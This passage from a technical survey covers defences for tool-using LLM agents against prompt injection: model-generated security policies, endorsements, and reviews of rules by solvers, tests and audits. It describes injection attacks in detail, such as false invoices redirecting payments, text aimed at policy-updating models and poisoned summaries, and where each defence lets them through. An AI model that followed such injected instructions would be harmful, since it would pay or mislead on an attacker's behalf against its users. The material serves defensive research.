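*SPA* has no such step, and it completes fewer tasks as a result. In tests on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, its checker rejected about 53% of runs, mostly because a plan passed untrusted tool results to a consequential tool. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29% with the checker. The checker stopped the attacks that had succeeded without it, about 0.4% of 949. The paper suggests endorsements of limited scope to recover some of the lost tasks, and lists automatic inference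 of policies as future work.

A rejected plan ends the task. The planner gets no explanation or second attempt, because otherwise it could keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. A programmer using Vaughan and Chong's tool can study its report and change the code, but an agent's user would have to study and change a plan written seconds ago and meant to run once.

Even with a complete plan, the analysis cannot inspect the quarantined model's step. It can show that the account number came from the email, but not that the model picked the right number. If the plan contains an endorsement, the analysis can find it and trace everything it affects, but the model that wrote the plan has then authorised the release.

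## The case for rules generated by a language model

When a planner writes an endorsement into its own plan, a language model authorises a release, a decision that traditional program analysis left to people. Some researchers think a model should make this decision for general-purpose agents, because what an agent may release depends on the user's request, and developers cannot write rules in advance for every possible request. They have a model write the rules for each task from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data, so that an attacker's email cannot influence the rules.

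A language model that writes these rules is called a policy generator. Most generated policies list the tool calls the agent may make and the arguments it may use, without mentioning labels. But a rule that lets the agent pay an account number from an email has the same effect as endorsing that number.

### One policy per request

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argued for generating rules with a language model and built a prototype called Conseca. Deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong when the user wants a summary, so no fixed rule about deletion suits both requests. Ideally, a personal security expert would write a policy for each request. Tsai and Bagdasarian see a language model as the closest practical substitute.

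Conseca's generator receives the user's request, the tool documentation and some "trusted context", such as email addresses and folder names, that the developer has judged safe to include. For each tool, it specifies whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The generated rules let the agent send mail only from the user's account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and do not let it delete anything. Ordinary code then enforces these rules.

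The conditions are text patterns, which are easy to get slightly wrong. A pattern that only looks for "@work.com" somewhere in an address also accepts "eve@work.com.example.net". Giving the generator more trusted context allows a more precise policy but also adds risk, because even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction to the generator.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now long out of date. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without a policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward security reports to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.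 The researchers describe such requests as a fundamental limit of the design, because the generator cannot predict what an unread email will ask for.

### Updating the policy during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the generator revise its policy as the agent learns more. Their system works as follows:

1. A model writes an initial policy from the request and the tool descriptions.
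2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need an update. It does not see the call's result at this point.
3. If an update may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. Progent applies the update automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. Any other update needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink unless someone agrees to expand them, even if an injection has taken over the model that proposes the updates.

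On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 39.9% without protection and 2.5% with the initial policy alone. With policy updates it was 1.0%, although the test automatically approved every update that expanded permissions. The updates helped because most removed permissions, and only 6% expanded them. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject a malicious recipient.

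The solver compares permissions but can't check whether an account is the right one. Suppose the initial policy allows a £420 payment to any account, because the user's request doesn't include the print shop's number. The assistant reads the false invoice, and the model proposes allowing payments only to the account on it. This removes permissions, so Progent applies the update, and the assistant can pay only the attacker. Suppose instead that the initial policy allows no payment until the assistant has found the number. Adding the number then expands the permissions, whether the invoice is genuine or false, and the user has to decide whether to allow it without knowing the shop's account number.

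In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) criticise Progent for letting the model that updates its policies read tool outputs, since an attacker can write text aimed at that model. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. But AgentDojo is a weak test of updates, because only 6 of its 97 tasks, by Xiang and colleagues' count, require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way. They argue that real work requires such changes much more often. For example, the files an agent will have to read to fix a bug cannot be identified at the start.

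### How Sapien's policies work

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, try to build this flexibility into the initial policy. The team includes Tsai and Bagdasarian. Their generator sees only the user's request and the tool documentation, and it writes a policy that describes permitted sequences of tool calls. The policy language has four main parts:

| Part | What it controls | Example |
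|---|---|---|
| Tool-call pattern | The order of calls | The agent may send an email only after reading the inbox |
| Predicate | An argument, by comparing it with earlier results | The agent may forward only an email from Acme that it has actually read |
| Deferred rule | Steps that depend on data the agent has yet to read | The agent fetches a to-do list, and the generator then writes rules for the tasks on it |
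| Semantic check | Meaning that code cannot test | A language model checks that an email faithfully summarises a document |

The patterns work like regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, but they match tool calls instead of characters. A policy can specify a sequence of calls, allow a choice between them, let them repeat, or let the steps of two independent subtasks interleave.

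Predicates are short Python functions that the generator writes along with the pattern. They can use anything an earlier call returned. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a policy can require the agent to read the transaction history and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in it. A list of permitted tools cannot express this, so it would let the agent send any amount to anyone.

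A deferred rule is a hole in the policy that the generator fills in later. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a certain web page, the initial policy allows the agent to fetch that page and nothing else. Sapien then gives the page's contents to the generator, which writes rules for the tasks listed there. If the page says to forward an invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary, the new rules allow one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient. Progent considers an update after every tool call, whereas Sapien calls the generator again only where the initial policy has a hole.

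In a semantic check, a language model answers a yes-or-no question about specific pieces of text. Injected text may cause the model to answer wrongly, but the policy's other conditions still apply, so at worst the check has no effect.

To enforce a policy, Sapien keeps track of every way in which the calls so far could fit it. Each possibility consists of a position in the policy and the results saved on the way there, and Sapien allows a call if at least one possibility permits it. For example, an agent that has to forward Acme's invoice and answer Bob's question might search the inbox twice. At first, either search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possibilities until the agent forwards a message, and then drops the one that doesn't fit. When Sapien denies a call, it doesn't ask the user but reports the failed condition to the agent, which can then try something else.

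### A predicate that acts as an endorsement

In Sapien's notation, a policy for the print-shop invoice might be:

`read_inbox@mail . send_money(to=PREDICATE(on_invoice), amount=420)`

The dot means "then", and `@mail` saves the messages under the name `mail`. The function `on_invoice` returns true if the proposed account number appears in a saved message that mentions the print shop. The rule fixes the amount and the order of the calls, and the agent cannot make up an account number. `on_invoice` also lets an untrusted number reach the payment tool, so it is an endorsement.

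The effect of the endorsement depends on what the predicate compares the number with:

| Condition on the account number | Print shop's number | Attacker's number |
|---|---|---|
| It has a valid format | Allowed | Allowed |
| It appears in a message about the print shop | Allowed | Allowed |
| It matches the print shop's entry in the supplier register | Allowed | Denied |

The generator could write the register check if the documentation describes a tool for searching the register. But Sapien does not require this check, because it does not track labels. A number from a stranger's email and a number from the register both reach a predicate as results of earlier calls. In a system with labels, the payment tool would reject the number from the email unless the policy contained an explicit exception. In Sapien, the same line of code is both the check and the exception, and a reader could easily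 mistake it for only a check.

Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that predicates read data an attacker may control. They argue that the attacker still cannot change the criteria, because the generator wrote them before any of that data arrived. They compare this to a traditional program that uses its trusted command-line arguments to work out which privileges it needs, gives up the rest, and only then reads from the network. They also expect the generator to make fewer accidental errors than the agent, since translating one request into a policy is a smaller job than carrying out a long task.

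This is a strong argument about who controls the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are strict enough, since an attacker who cannot change a criterion may still be able to meet it. Isolation can also make the criteria looser. The generator has no access to the inbox or the user's contacts, so it can't include the print shop's address in a criterion. It can only use words from the request, which an attacker can put in a false invoice.

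### Testing policies against a hijacked agent

Most benchmarks plant injections and count how often they work, so their results depend on both the strength of the policy and the model's resistance to injection. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allows any sequence of tool calls that reaches the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every semantic check passes and that a deferred rule based on attacker-controlled text permits everything.

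They counted an attack as blocked if the policy ruled out a tool that the attack needs. They counted it as successful if the policy admitted the benchmark's own attack sequence, or one found by a model that was searching for a way through. They judged the remaining cases by hand. For comparison, a model also generated a simple list of permitted tools for each task. The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of policy blocked:

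| Benchmark | Models | Attacks per model | Allow-list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Four | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks | Four | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The AgentDojo attacks often need a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task, so even an allow-list of tool names blocks most of them. Toolathlon's tasks are longer and draw on more than 600 tools. Toolathlon contains no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own, aimed at the tools and data that each task requires. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the summary to call a rejected candidate a "strong hire". Sapien blocked about twice as many of these attacks as the allow-lists did, but still let more than a third through.

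These figures are not comparable with the attack success rates of other systems, because a real model would resist many of the attacks and a real semantic check would catch some. Sapien had one advantage over the allow-lists, because its generator reviewed and corrected its first draft, while the allow-list generator had only one attempt.

The test assumes that nobody has tampered with the generator, although it does penalise the generator's mistakes, since a loose policy admits attacks. Tiffany and colleagues allow for an attacker who has altered the agent's model, but each run used the same model for the agent and the generator. If an attacker altered that model, both would be compromised, so Sapien's protection against such attackers depends on using a separate, trustworthy model as the generator.

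### The cost in completed tasks and time

Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Depending on the model, they completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. On the 20-task Toolathlon set, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. Garby and colleagues measured a much larger loss for CaMeL's policies, although the models and tasks differed.

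Detailed policies sometimes helped agents complete tasks. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, and one item requires a reply. The allow-list generator forbade sending email because the request didn't mention it, so the task failed. Sapien deferred the decision, then allowed email only to the list's sender. On the Toolathlon tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they needed about 20% fewer steps with it, perhaps because the policy also served as an outline of the work.

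The failures that Sapien's policies caused often came from wrong assumptions about data the generator couldn't see. In one case, the user's request contained the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database entry was "London Luxury", so an exact match failed. On AgentDojo, agents followed a denied call with an allowed one only 31% of the time, because most denials blocked the action the user wanted. An approval request would have let the user correct such a mistake, but Sapien leaves the agent to find another way.

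Writing the policies also takes time. AgentDojo tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, which take much longer, Sapien increased the average time by about a quarter.

### Plans that contain their own endorsements

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in their LLMbda language, keeps the labels and has the model write the exceptions. Its planner turns the user's request into a program and inserts an endorsement wherever it expects untrusted data to need one. These endorsements take effect because the planner works from trusted data.

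First drafts often fail, however, and a failed attempt on real data would leave untrusted error messages in the planner's conversation. By the usual label rules, the next draft would then be untrusted and its endorsements would do nothing. Randori avoids this by rehearsing:

1. The planner writes a program for the request.
2. Randori runs the program in a mock bank, where payments change nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text.
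3. If the program fails, the planner revises it and Randori tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. The planner writes a final version, with instructions not to carry over any details from the mock data.
5. Randori runs the final version on the real account with all label checks on.

Garby and colleagues had to tell the planner that the bank was a simulation, because models otherwise often refused to write code that sends money. The statement was true in the experiment, but a real bank would need another solution.

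Without endorsements, Randori completed five or six fewer of its 48 banking runs, depending on the model. Each figure has a margin of error of 20 to 24 percentage points, so the totals alone would not establish a difference. Stronger evidence is that three of the 16 tasks cannot be done without an endorsement, because they depend on an untrusted file. These three tasks account for nine runs per model, and two of the tasks were hard even with endorsements.

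The benchmark tests security by pairing the 16 tasks with nine attacks, giving 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never use, so it fails regardless of labels. Only the other 47 test the labels. Each was run three times with each of three models, for a total of 423 attacked runs. Randori's only two failures were among these runs. Both were with GPT-5.2, and in both the attacker had replaced the payment file.

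Garby and colleagues did not rerun GPT-5.2 without endorsements. The two models they reran resisted every attack with and without endorsements, so the comparison shows how much more work the models complete with endorsements but not how much endorsements weaken security.

Randori's endorsements are easier to find than Sapien's because each one appears by name in the plan, but they are no easier to limit. Garby and colleagues considered allowing endorsements only for values from a short fixed list, which would cap how much information an attacker could convey, but an account number cannot come from such a list. They accept that their formal methods do not determine which account number gets through.

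### Whether anyone still needs to write or audit policies

Tiffany and colleagues suggest that current models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies". Their experiments support much of this claim. Nobody corrected the generated policies, which left a hijacked agent with few ways to do harm on AgentDojo.

People still set some of the rules. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers banned a tool that runs arbitrary Python code and required every policy that allowed command-line access to limit which commands could run. They also note that a request doesn't show whether the user would want to confirm a large transfer, so an organisation that wants confirmation has to add a separate policy. In 2025, Tsai and Bagdasarian expected developers to keep expert-written policies for risky actions, such as unlocking a door, and expected experts to audit the generator's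 stated reasons. *ActGov* (2026), which also has a model draft the rules, requires an administrator to review them before deployment.

The generator can also lack facts that an organisation has. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a second benchmark, ASB, where generated policies reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told the two kinds of tool apart without knowing which to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attack succeeded.

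Ambiguous requests cause a different problem, because only the user has the missing information. If a user writes "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two people named Bob, Sapien allows a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. A request to "handle my inbox" allows far more. Xiang and colleagues give the example of summarising "urgent" emails. Users differ on what counts as urgent, and the paper argues that even a perfect model could not resolve such cases without asking. Tiffany and colleagues propose asking the user to clarify before the generator starts. That would probably be easier for the user than auditing a policy, but the user would still supply part of the rule.

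### Requests that hand the decision to the data

Some requests are clear but leave the choice of actions to a document. *Trident* (2026), which describes a newer design, sorts requests by how much they leave open. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing open. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the email's sender and subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything to the email, and *Trident* argues that in that case no policy can always separate the user's intent from an attacker's.

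Sapien handles such requests with deferred rules. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who tells the agent to follow a web page has in effect typed the page into the request. They also argue that an attacker who can edit the page doesn't need an injection, because they can add a task to the list. The argument that the page is part of the request is reasonable for a to-do list that only the user can edit, but much weaker for an email, a shared document or a public page, where the user may want the obvious tasks done without having agreed to whatever else someone adds.

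In these cases, isolating the generator no longer protects the rules, because the generator reads the attacker's text. Randori's planner never reads the file, but its endorsement lets the file's contents determine who gets paid. In Garby and colleagues' tests of CaMeL with its policies off, a planner that was told to follow a file's instructions wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool. Text in the file could then trigger any of those tools, and attacks succeeded that separating the planner from the data should have stopped.

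*Trident* offers a compromise for requests that leave only part of the decision open. In its main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email, which includes an invoice. An administrator has already written a template that allows

one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record on file

The policy model reads only the request, the administrator's policy and the tool definitions. It can select this template and lower the limit, but it cannot write a template or loosen one. The account number comes from the vendor record, so the email can influence only which of the three vendors on file gets the money. The amount is less well protected because no trusted record contains it, and a false invoice could still cause an overpayment up to the limit.

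Trident also limits how much the planner can learn from untrusted data. Each small answer about an email counts against a budget of β bits, and each signal that an attacker could trigger, such as a failed call, counts against a second budget of σ bits. With everything else fixed, the attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

observable courses of action. This adds up the information across all the small answers, which the type labels in FIDES do not do. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted data, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person handled the approval requests. The comparison included Progent, CaMeL and FIDES but not Sapien.

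For the print shop, the template is the supplier-register check. An administrator would write it once, and a model would apply it to each suitable request. The model adapts the rule to the task, and a person still decides what counts as good evidence for an account number.

### The attacks that generated policies still admit

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien's policies let through:

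| Reason | Share on AgentDojo | Share on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The harm lies in the meaning of some content, or the user delegated the task to untrusted data | 82.1% | 84% |
| The generator wrote a looser rule than it could have | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left read-only tools unrestricted | 16.1% | None reported |

An auditor could catch many of the loose rules. One policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient could be. Another misnamed an argument, which left the real one unrestricted. A simple program could also detect that mistake. On AgentDojo, an auditor might also restrict the reading tools, but this could block pages the agent needs.

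Correcting every loose rule would still leave most of the successful attacks. If loose rules account for 16% of the successes in the full Toolathlon test, fixing them all would raise the share of blocked attacks from 64.6% to about 70%. Most of the other successful attacks put false content into something the user asked for. A policy for the interview task has to let the agent write the summary, and an auditor reading that policy would find nothing wrong with it. Someone would have to compare the finished summary with the interview notes to notice that it presented a rejected candidate as a strong hire.

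## How rules are reviewed and what review catches

A rule that lets an attacker's account number through can still compile without errors, run for months and approve every genuine invoice. To find the flaw, someone has to compare the rule with what the company wanted. Reviewers can read the rule, test it, analyze it with a solver or audit what it has released. Most of these methods can reveal the flaw in the format rule, which endorses any well-formed account number, but only if the reviewer already has a better requirement to compare it with.

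Much of the evidence comes from access control, the older practice of specifying which people and programs may do what to which resources. Companies often write access-control policies in dedicated languages such as Rego and Cedar, and researchers have measured how well language models write such policies.

### How often unreviewed rules are wrong

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, used a single prompt to ask Claude to turn each of 372 English statements about access into Rego code. Claude returned code for only 77. Of those, 57 compiled, passed a style checker and gave the expected answers in automatic tests.

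Claude did worse on statements that forbid something, getting the meaning wrong in 5 of 8 policies (62.5%). With only 8 policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%. Claude typically set the default answer to "not allowed" without writing a rule that denies the action. Such code can compile and pass the style checker, but the action is still allowed if another rule allows it.

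Dropped conditions are closer to a loose endorsement. Claude left out the ownership condition, such as one that lets people see only their own records, in 3 of the 5 policies that needed one. It left out a status condition, such as "pending", in 4 of 9. A rule for "the assigned nurse" can likewise become a rule for every nurse.

In *AUTOCEDAR* (2026), Vatsa, Shome and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna write Cedar policies for 200 requirements and compared each with a reference policy. Only 132 permitted exactly the same requests as the reference, although the model received the correct list of user types, actions and attributes for every case. Such errors can look small, as in an example from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), where a model-written policy meant to let developers read project files grants access to `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`.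 According to the same paper, handwritten policies are also hard to verify.

Invalid code is a minor problem by comparison. In *Reparo* (2026), models produced valid policies in 99–100% of cases when they could use a validator's error messages to repair them.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to extract rules for an agent's tool calls from written customer-service policies. Of the candidate rules, 29 of 79 for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer named real tools but could not work. One turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a block on every tool, including the two that perform authentication. A much larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake. A simple program can find these faults by comparing each rule with the tools' descriptions. Users would probably notice them anyway, because the agent stops working, but they have no reason to complain about a rule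 that permits too much.

### Five checks on the account-number rule

The table shows five review methods applied to the format rule, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Audit comes last because it examines real releases, but the money may already be gone when the audit takes place.

| Method | What it would reveal about the format rule |
|---|---|
| Reading | The fault, if the reader asks who can supply the number |
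| Tests of allowed and forbidden cases | The fault, if a test uses a well-formed number that belongs to someone else |
| Mutation tests | Nothing, though they can reveal weak tests for a better rule |
| Formal query | The fault and an example of it, if someone has stated that the number must belong to the supplier |
| Audit of releases | The fault, once someone compares the endorsed numbers with the supplier register |

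**Reading.** The format rule fits on one line, and a reviewer who only compares the code with its description will find that they match. Longer policies are harder to review this way. *interwhen* (2026), which uses models to write code that checks policy compliance, warns that inspecting such code by hand takes expertise, especially when there are many rules.

A language model can help review rules by translating each one back into plain language and comparing it with the sentence it came from. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), such a check found 94.6% of 650 deliberately inserted errors. It missed five of the real errors, all of them well-formed rules that stayed close to the wording of their source. Three of the five had lost a condition. The format rule could escape in the same way if the company's written instruction is to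 pay invoices with a valid account number, because the rule would translate back into almost the same sentence.

**Tests.** The obvious tests check that the rule accepts the print shop's number and refuses a number with a digit missing. The format rule passes both, but it would also accept a well-formed number belonging to someone else. Only a test with such a number would reveal the flaw, and a person who writes that test has already thought of the attack.

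Automatic test writing can make this worse. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy built a longer pipeline that raised the share of correct policies across all 372 statements from 15.3% to 50.3%, but it writes the tests from the same analysis of the sentence that it uses to write the policy. If a test request that the policy should refuse meets all the rule's conditions, the pipeline changes the request until it breaks one of them. With the format rule, this would replace a thief's well-formed number with a malformed one, and the test would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge the risk of correlated errors and plan to have separate models or people write the tests.

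Past records are also a weak test of a rule. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a model inferred access rules from a log and missed one of nine, because the correct rule and a broader one both covered the same 54 approved requests. The broader rule then allowed a request that it should have refused. Similarly, if every past invoice was genuine, both the format rule and the register rule would fit the company's records.

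Yu and colleagues replay new rules over recordings of an unprotected agent. They flag a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, and they caught one that refused 95.9%. This check finds rules that are too strict. The format rule would pass it because it refuses no genuine payment.

Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A program makes small changes to a rule, such as deleting a condition or turning a permission into a prohibition, and at least one test should fail for each changed version, or mutant. *Text2NGAC* (2026) used eight kinds of change and 30 mutants of each kind per dataset. This revealed a gap in the system's own checking program that its developers had not noticed before shipping it. Some mutants pass every test because the change does not affect any decision, so a surviving mutant does not always indicate a gap. *One Policy,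 Four Interception Points* (2026) applied the method to the engines that enforce agent policies. Many of the 45 surviving changes to Rego code were harmless, while others revealed untested limits, such as the exact maximum length of a path.

The format rule would do well in such a test. If a mutant drops the format check, the test with the missing digit fails and the mutant is caught. The mutation score is perfect but the rule is still wrong, because mutation can't delete a condition the rule never had. The method is more useful for the register rule. A mutant that replaces the register match with a format check survives unless the tests include someone else's well-formed number, so the developer learns which test to add.

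Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, did something similar by hand. Their policies for agents' tools gave the right answer in 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and 8 with a sequence of calls. In one sequence, an agent reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on an outside service, and each call would be acceptable alone. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about sequences from one version of the policy, that version still got all 12 single calls right but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 sequences, so tests of single calls would have missed the problem.

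Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the policy, so the perfect score shows mainly that the code does what they intended. They stress that a deterministic policy can still be wrong. For future policies, they recommend checking that the tests exercise every rule (rule coverage), along with mutation tests, scenarios written by independent authors and formal proofs of critical properties.

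**Formal queries.** A solver can consider every possible account number instead of a few examples. To check the format rule, a reviewer could ask whether any number n satisfies

valid(n) and n ≠ register(print shop)

The solver would return someone else's well-formed number as a counterexample. If the reviewer instead asked whether the rule ever endorses a malformed number, the solver would prove that it never does, even though the rule would still allow the payment to the thief.

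Reviewers can compare two versions of a policy without first stating a requirement it must meet. Cedar has a tool that can decide whether one policy permits everything another does and produce a request on which they differ. A similar tool for endorsements would show what changed if a developer replaced the register match with a format check. Sapien's worst-case test was also a search for harm that a policy permits, but it relied on a model's search and human judgement. A solver could have covered every case.

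**Audit.** An auditor can compare every endorsed account number with the supplier register, and the first payment to a thief would stand out. An honest invoice from an unregistered supplier might reveal the faulty rule sooner, because the rule would have endorsed that number too. The log has to link each payment to the release that allowed it. The single-use releases in *Agent libOS* would suit this, since each covers one exact call. Evaluations of systems like this one count blocked attacks and completed tasks, so they don't show how many wrong releases an auditor would find.

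### Approving small statements of intent

Vatsa and colleagues try to settle what a policy should require before anyone writes it. Their system, AutoCedar, works as follows:

1. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as user types, actions and attributes, and a reviewer approves each item.
2. The model sorts the sentences of the requirements document into ways of gaining access and restrictions on access. The reviewer approves this map and decides any question the document leaves open, such as whether a list of permitted cases is complete.
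3. For each requirement, the model writes a short Cedar statement. The reviewer compares a plain-English version with the source sentence.
4. A program combines the approved statements into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.
5. A model writes the policy, and a verifier compares it with the floors and ceilings. Each failure goes back to the model as a repair instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with a counterexample.

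Let q be a type of request, such as users downloading tracks, and P the set of requests that the policy permits. If Lq contains every request in the floors for q, and Uq every request of that type within the ceilings, the policy passes when

Lq ⊆ P ∩ q ⊆ Uq

In the paper's running example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The verifier found that the producer could now download an embargoed track, and AutoCedar generated an instruction to tighten the policy. The ceiling stays fixed while the model works, so the model cannot change it to make a failing policy pass.

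AutoCedar matched the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, while direct generation with the same model matched it in 132. Part of the benefit comes from AutoCedar's repair instructions. On 100 tasks with floors and ceilings supplied in advance, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 when it saw the floors and ceilings but had only one attempt. It succeeded in 94 when it could retry with the verifier's ordinary messages, and in all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions.

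AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed verification, but 19 still differed from the reference. In all 19, the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 16, the only fault was a floor that required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied.

Such mistakes can begin with the vocabulary. If it records that a user has the role "band member" but not which band, members of any band can download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this, so the reviewer has to catch it at the start. An endorsement could fail in the same way. If a reviewer approved "the format is valid" as the meaning of "the account number is valid", the verifier would certify a rule that checks only the format. Because the statement is short, the reviewer might more easily notice that it doesn't mention the supplier.

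The reviewer in AutoCedar can be a person or a language model, but the experiments do not yet evaluate human review. Vatsa and colleagues asked 14 people to compare excerpts from AutoCedar's policies with excerpts from directly generated ones, and the participants preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. They judged finished policies, so the result doesn't show how well people would decide whether to approve the small statements that determine those policies.

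### A solver before the administrator

*ActGov* describes a similar division of work for agents. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless runs and known attacks. The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each tool call, such as where an argument came from and whether the task permits sending data out. A solver then looks for facts r and a decision v that fit the policy P but violate a safety requirement A:

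there exist r and v such that r is possible, P(r, v) holds and A(r, v) does not

Any solution goes back to the model as a counterexample. Once the solver finds no more, an administrator reviews the rules before deployment.

This method comes closer to information-flow control than AutoCedar does because the facts include an argument's origin. Suppose A forbids payments to accounts taken from untrusted content. The solver would then find a counterexample to the format rule in a payment whose account number has a valid format but an untrusted origin. However, the proof covers only the rules, and a language model determines each argument's origin while the agent works. If the model mislabels the thief's number as one the user supplied, the payment can satisfy every rule.

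With ActGov, no attack succeeded on the AgentDojo test cases. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which the agent often has to follow instructions from third parties, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without protection. The paper also includes runs without human review, but those runs also differed in other ways. The table compares AgentDyn results for the same agent model, DeepSeek-v4-pro.

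| | With human review | Without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the rules | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| Rounds of refinement | 10 | 5 |
| Share of the training cases used | All | Half |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Attack success rate | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The researchers also adjusted the prompts during the main experiments. The difference in completed tasks could come from any of these changes. The attack success rate was the same. A reviewed policy also applies only to the kind of work it was written for. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the same agent completed just 10% of the AgentDyn tasks.

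### Automatic critics without a reference policy

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) leave most of the review to software. Gemini 3 Pro turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules. A "hard critic", an ordinary program, rejects syntax errors, names that don't exist, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A "soft critic", made from smaller models, checks whether the rules preserve the original meaning. Gemini then revises its draft in response to both.

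Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had written the policy and hand-coded 23 of its rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their pipeline covers substantially more. When they replayed 300 ordinary runs that had taken place under the hand-coded rules, their own policy blocked 167.

That result could mean better coverage, as Mondl and colleagues argue, or excessive strictness. Among ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record, the policy blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on the setup. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. Because the test replayed earlier runs, the agent could not respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so the test doesn't measure how much work the agent could complete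 under the policy. The test also had no reference policy for judging which runs should have been blocked. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict policies lead developers to turn protection off.

The hard critic would accept the format rule because it is well formed, contradicts nothing and has an effect, so the soft critic would have to detect the missing link to the supplier. *Agent libOS* uses model judgements more safely, since they can refuse or escalate a release but cannot approve one.

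### Hand-corrected examples for data-flow rules

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, generate rules about where data comes from. Their system stores an agent's tool calls and results as database tables and tracks which rows contributed to each new call. A rule can name a destination, the required source and a condition that connects them. In one task, the user wants to reorder a shirt, so the product number must come from the matching row of the order history. A product number from an advertisement breaks the rule, even though the product exists.

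A rule for the invoice could require the account number to come from the print shop's row in the supplier register. A carelessly written rule might name the inbox as the source instead. A reviewer would probably find this mistake more easily than an inadequate format check, because the rule names the source.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules. The researchers first generated rules for 10 tasks and corrected them by hand. They then used 6 to 12 examples per benchmark to guide the model on the remaining tasks. They acknowledge that some rules in the resulting policies may be irrelevant, too strict or too loose, and that others may be missing.

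The rules worked well despite these faults. Across four benchmarks, average attack success rates fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. On AgentDyn, an agent based on Qwen3 235B completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. Part of the success came from telling the agent which condition had failed and where to find acceptable data. Compared with having no defence, the agent completed 6.5 percentage points more tasks with this feedback, but 36.2 points fewer when the system ended the run at the first violation.

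Summers and colleagues compare their system with other defences and with no defence, but not with rules generated from uncorrected examples. The results therefore don't show how many errors the hand correction removed, or whether the strict rules that made one model fail some AgentDojo tasks would have been worse without the correction.

### From permissions to data flows

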